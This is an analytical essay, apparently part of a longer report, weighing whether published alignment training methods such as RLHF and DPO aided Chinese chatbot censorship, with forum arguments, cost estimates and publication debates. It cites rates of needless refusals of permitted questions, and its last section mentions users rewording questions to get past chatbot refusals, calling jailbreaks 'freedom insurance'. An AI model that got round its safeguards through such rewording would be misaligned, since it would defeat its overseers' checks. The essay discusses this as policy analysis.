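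Oliver Habryka disagreed, arguing that it would have been much harder to produce good supervised data and to control the model in detail, "including preventing the AI from saying controversial things". He thought that had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were much weaker.

Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he called "economically unviable". But another forum member had only guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is also imperfect. Another commenter noted that the supervised model had learned from the answers human reviewers rated highest, so it had already benefited from human feedback, and that the newer model may have had different pretraining data.

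The experiments on political fine-tuning can't settle this, because most of them started from models that their makers had already trained as assistants. They show that a few examples can change such a model's political answers, but not how good a censored chatbot would be if no one had ever used preference training.

### Did RLHF create the product?

An indirect version of the objection is that RLHF helped censors by making chatbots good enough to release. A government gains little from controlling a chatbot nobody uses, but ChatGPT reached about 100 million monthly users within two months of its release.

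Habryka guessed that ChatGPT's effect on AI progress was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that this was only 2–5% of total investment, which Habryka had put at $200–500 billion for 2023, and estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without ChatGPT's release. These estimates concern the general pace of AI, so they are only loosely relevant to when a usable chatbot would have reached China.

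Even if Habryka is right about RLHF, this argument applies to almost any research that improves chatbots. As another participant in the discussion pointed out, language researchers at Google, not alignment researchers, introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern chatbots, and generative pretraining had no connection with alignment either. Both contributed at least as much to chatbots as RLHF did. Anyone who thinks RLHF should have stayed secret because it made chatbots useful has the same reason to object to publishing the other two, and that reason is not specific to censorship.

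Chatbots gave the state a new way to spread its account of events, but they also complicated censorship, because companies now had a machine that could write forbidden sentences no person had written before.

Still, Habryka's point about control does apply to alignment in particular. A Chinese company is legally responsible for its chatbot's output, so it might not have dared release a powerful model that it couldn't control. In that case, withholding the research would have left China with fewer chatbots or delayed their release. Xiaoice is evidence against this, since its developers kept it running with a crude filter. But Xiaoice mostly made small talk, and a general assistant that writes essays on request could get its maker into trouble in many more ways.

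### Does better training make censorship bearable?

The cost argument, which assumes less, is that although censors have other tools, better training reduces the damage censorship does to the product, so companies can censor more.

Chinese platforms do face this tension. Batke and Edelson quote researchers who found that Weibo has to censor enough to satisfy the government "without being so intrusive as to discourage users". They also cite work by Blake Miller showing that platforms sometimes disobey the government to keep users engaged. A method that blocked only what the government wanted blocked would remove much of the reason to disobey.

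The damage could resemble the errors of early chatbots. When Yu asked a version of Alibaba's model on a Chinese platform about the rule of law, its answer followed the official position but included phrases such as "the rule of Frosty" and mixed in the Chinese for "tomato trade". Yu nevertheless thought Chinese companies had found a workable balance between control and quality by early 2024.

Users may also tolerate a lot of censorship. The political scientist Daniela Stockmann told Batke and Edelson that people in China choose platforms for their topics and communities, and sometimes end up on more heavily censored ones as a result. If every legal chatbot has to follow the same rules, a user annoyed by one has few alternatives. The commercial cost would be greater abroad, where Chinese models compete with ones that answer freely.

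Suppose a service receives 10 million questions a day, and 2% of them (200,000) are permitted questions close to a forbidden subject. If better training cuts needless refusals of these from 25% to 5%, the service answers 40,000 more questions a day. That's a big improvement for people who ask about Chinese history, but it's only 0.4% of all questions, so revenue might barely change. Approval could be a stronger reason to adopt the method, since a 25% refusal rate on the official bank of permitted questions would be five times the suggested limit.

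To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to build several censored versions of one pretrained model, using a filter alone, SFT, SFT followed by DPO, and a constitutional method. They would have to adjust each version until it stopped the same share of forbidden questions, say 95%, before they could fairly compare needless refusals, resistance to rewording, computing power and staff hours. To find out whether users care about the differences, a company would have to assign users to the versions at random and count how many came back. Companies routinely run tests like this but seldom publish the results.

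There is even less evidence that AI has saved the state money. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's overall spending on "stability maintenance", which one Taiwanese study put at 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019. An analysis of censorship job advertisements from 2015 to 2022, cited by Batke and Edelson, found no evidence that technical breakthroughs had much effect on hiring. Both findings mainly concern policing what people post, and most of the advertisements predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about the cost of censoring a chatbot.

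### Would Chinese laboratories have found the methods themselves?

If someone else can discover a method, withholding it only delays a censor. Christiano is "pretty skeptical" that nobody else would have developed RLHF. He thinks that if people had not adopted it, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well. Habryka replied that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused company to have set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. Neither discussed Chinese laboratories.

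Chinese researchers have since shown that they can improve on such methods. DeepSeek's researchers devised GRPO, and the team that built the CHILLGuard filter devised a variant of DPO. This is good evidence of their skill, but weaker evidence that they could have discovered such methods independently, since both teams built on published work.

But a company that moderates content could come up with the basic idea of RLHF without much difficulty. Chinese platforms already employed thousands of people to judge whether text was acceptable. A worker at one search engine told an interviewer that frontline reviewers inspect more than 10,000 items a day. A company could have asked these reviewers to rate a chatbot's answers and fine-tuned the model on the best ones, much as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002.

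A lack of labour would not have prevented censorship. If 100 reviewers each compared one pair of responses a minute for eight hours a day, they could match in three days the total number of human comparisons used to train Anthropic's first constitutional model.

Even without a paper, ChatGPT would also have shown rivals that such a chatbot was possible, and they could have collected its answers for SFT. A delay of a year or two seems plausible for a well-funded Chinese laboratory, but that is a guess. In his defence of RLHF, Christiano argues that most of the effect of any research comes from making things happen sooner, so he doesn't treat such delays as worthless.

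Censors may lack data more than they lack methods. Law describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which repression leaves a state with few examples of the dissent it wants its software to recognize. People censor themselves or use coded language, and posts from foreign platforms only partly fill the gap because people there write differently. CHILLGuard got around some of this by using uncensored foreign models to write forbidden prompts. Those models had downloadable weights, which would still have been available if the alignment papers had stayed secret.

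### Arguments about publication

Few people have argued for secrecy with censorship specifically in mind. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* recommends that alignment researchers imagine the worst malicious use of an idea before sharing it. For the riskiest ideas, it suggests rules like those the AI safety company Conjecture uses for dangerous information.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* recommends nearly the opposite. It proposes putting alignment training code in public repositories and keeping capabilities under control, partly because AI may strengthen a state's power over its citizens more than their power to resist. The plan depends on every developer being open, especially the least willing. Outsiders could see the political part of Chinese companies' training only if those companies published their procedures, and companies that refused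 would still get everyone else's code.

Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, despite their warning. They argue that without it chatbots would do more harm to vulnerable users and give more help to criminals. They ask for independent audits, competition between models, and benchmarks that measure political censorship around the world. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese models came from open research of this kind. Secrecy would have made it harder for Naseh and colleagues to measure R1's censorship, and for Perplexity to remove it.

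The case for withholding research is strongest for work on resistance to jailbreaks. Ball and Hackemann discuss a libertarian view, which they don't share, that jailbreaks are "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get past internet blocks. Chinese users can still often get a forbidden answer by rewording a question, and they would lose this access if a method reliably stopped it. The same method would also stop people from getting instructions for a weapon, and researchers can't publish it for that use alone.
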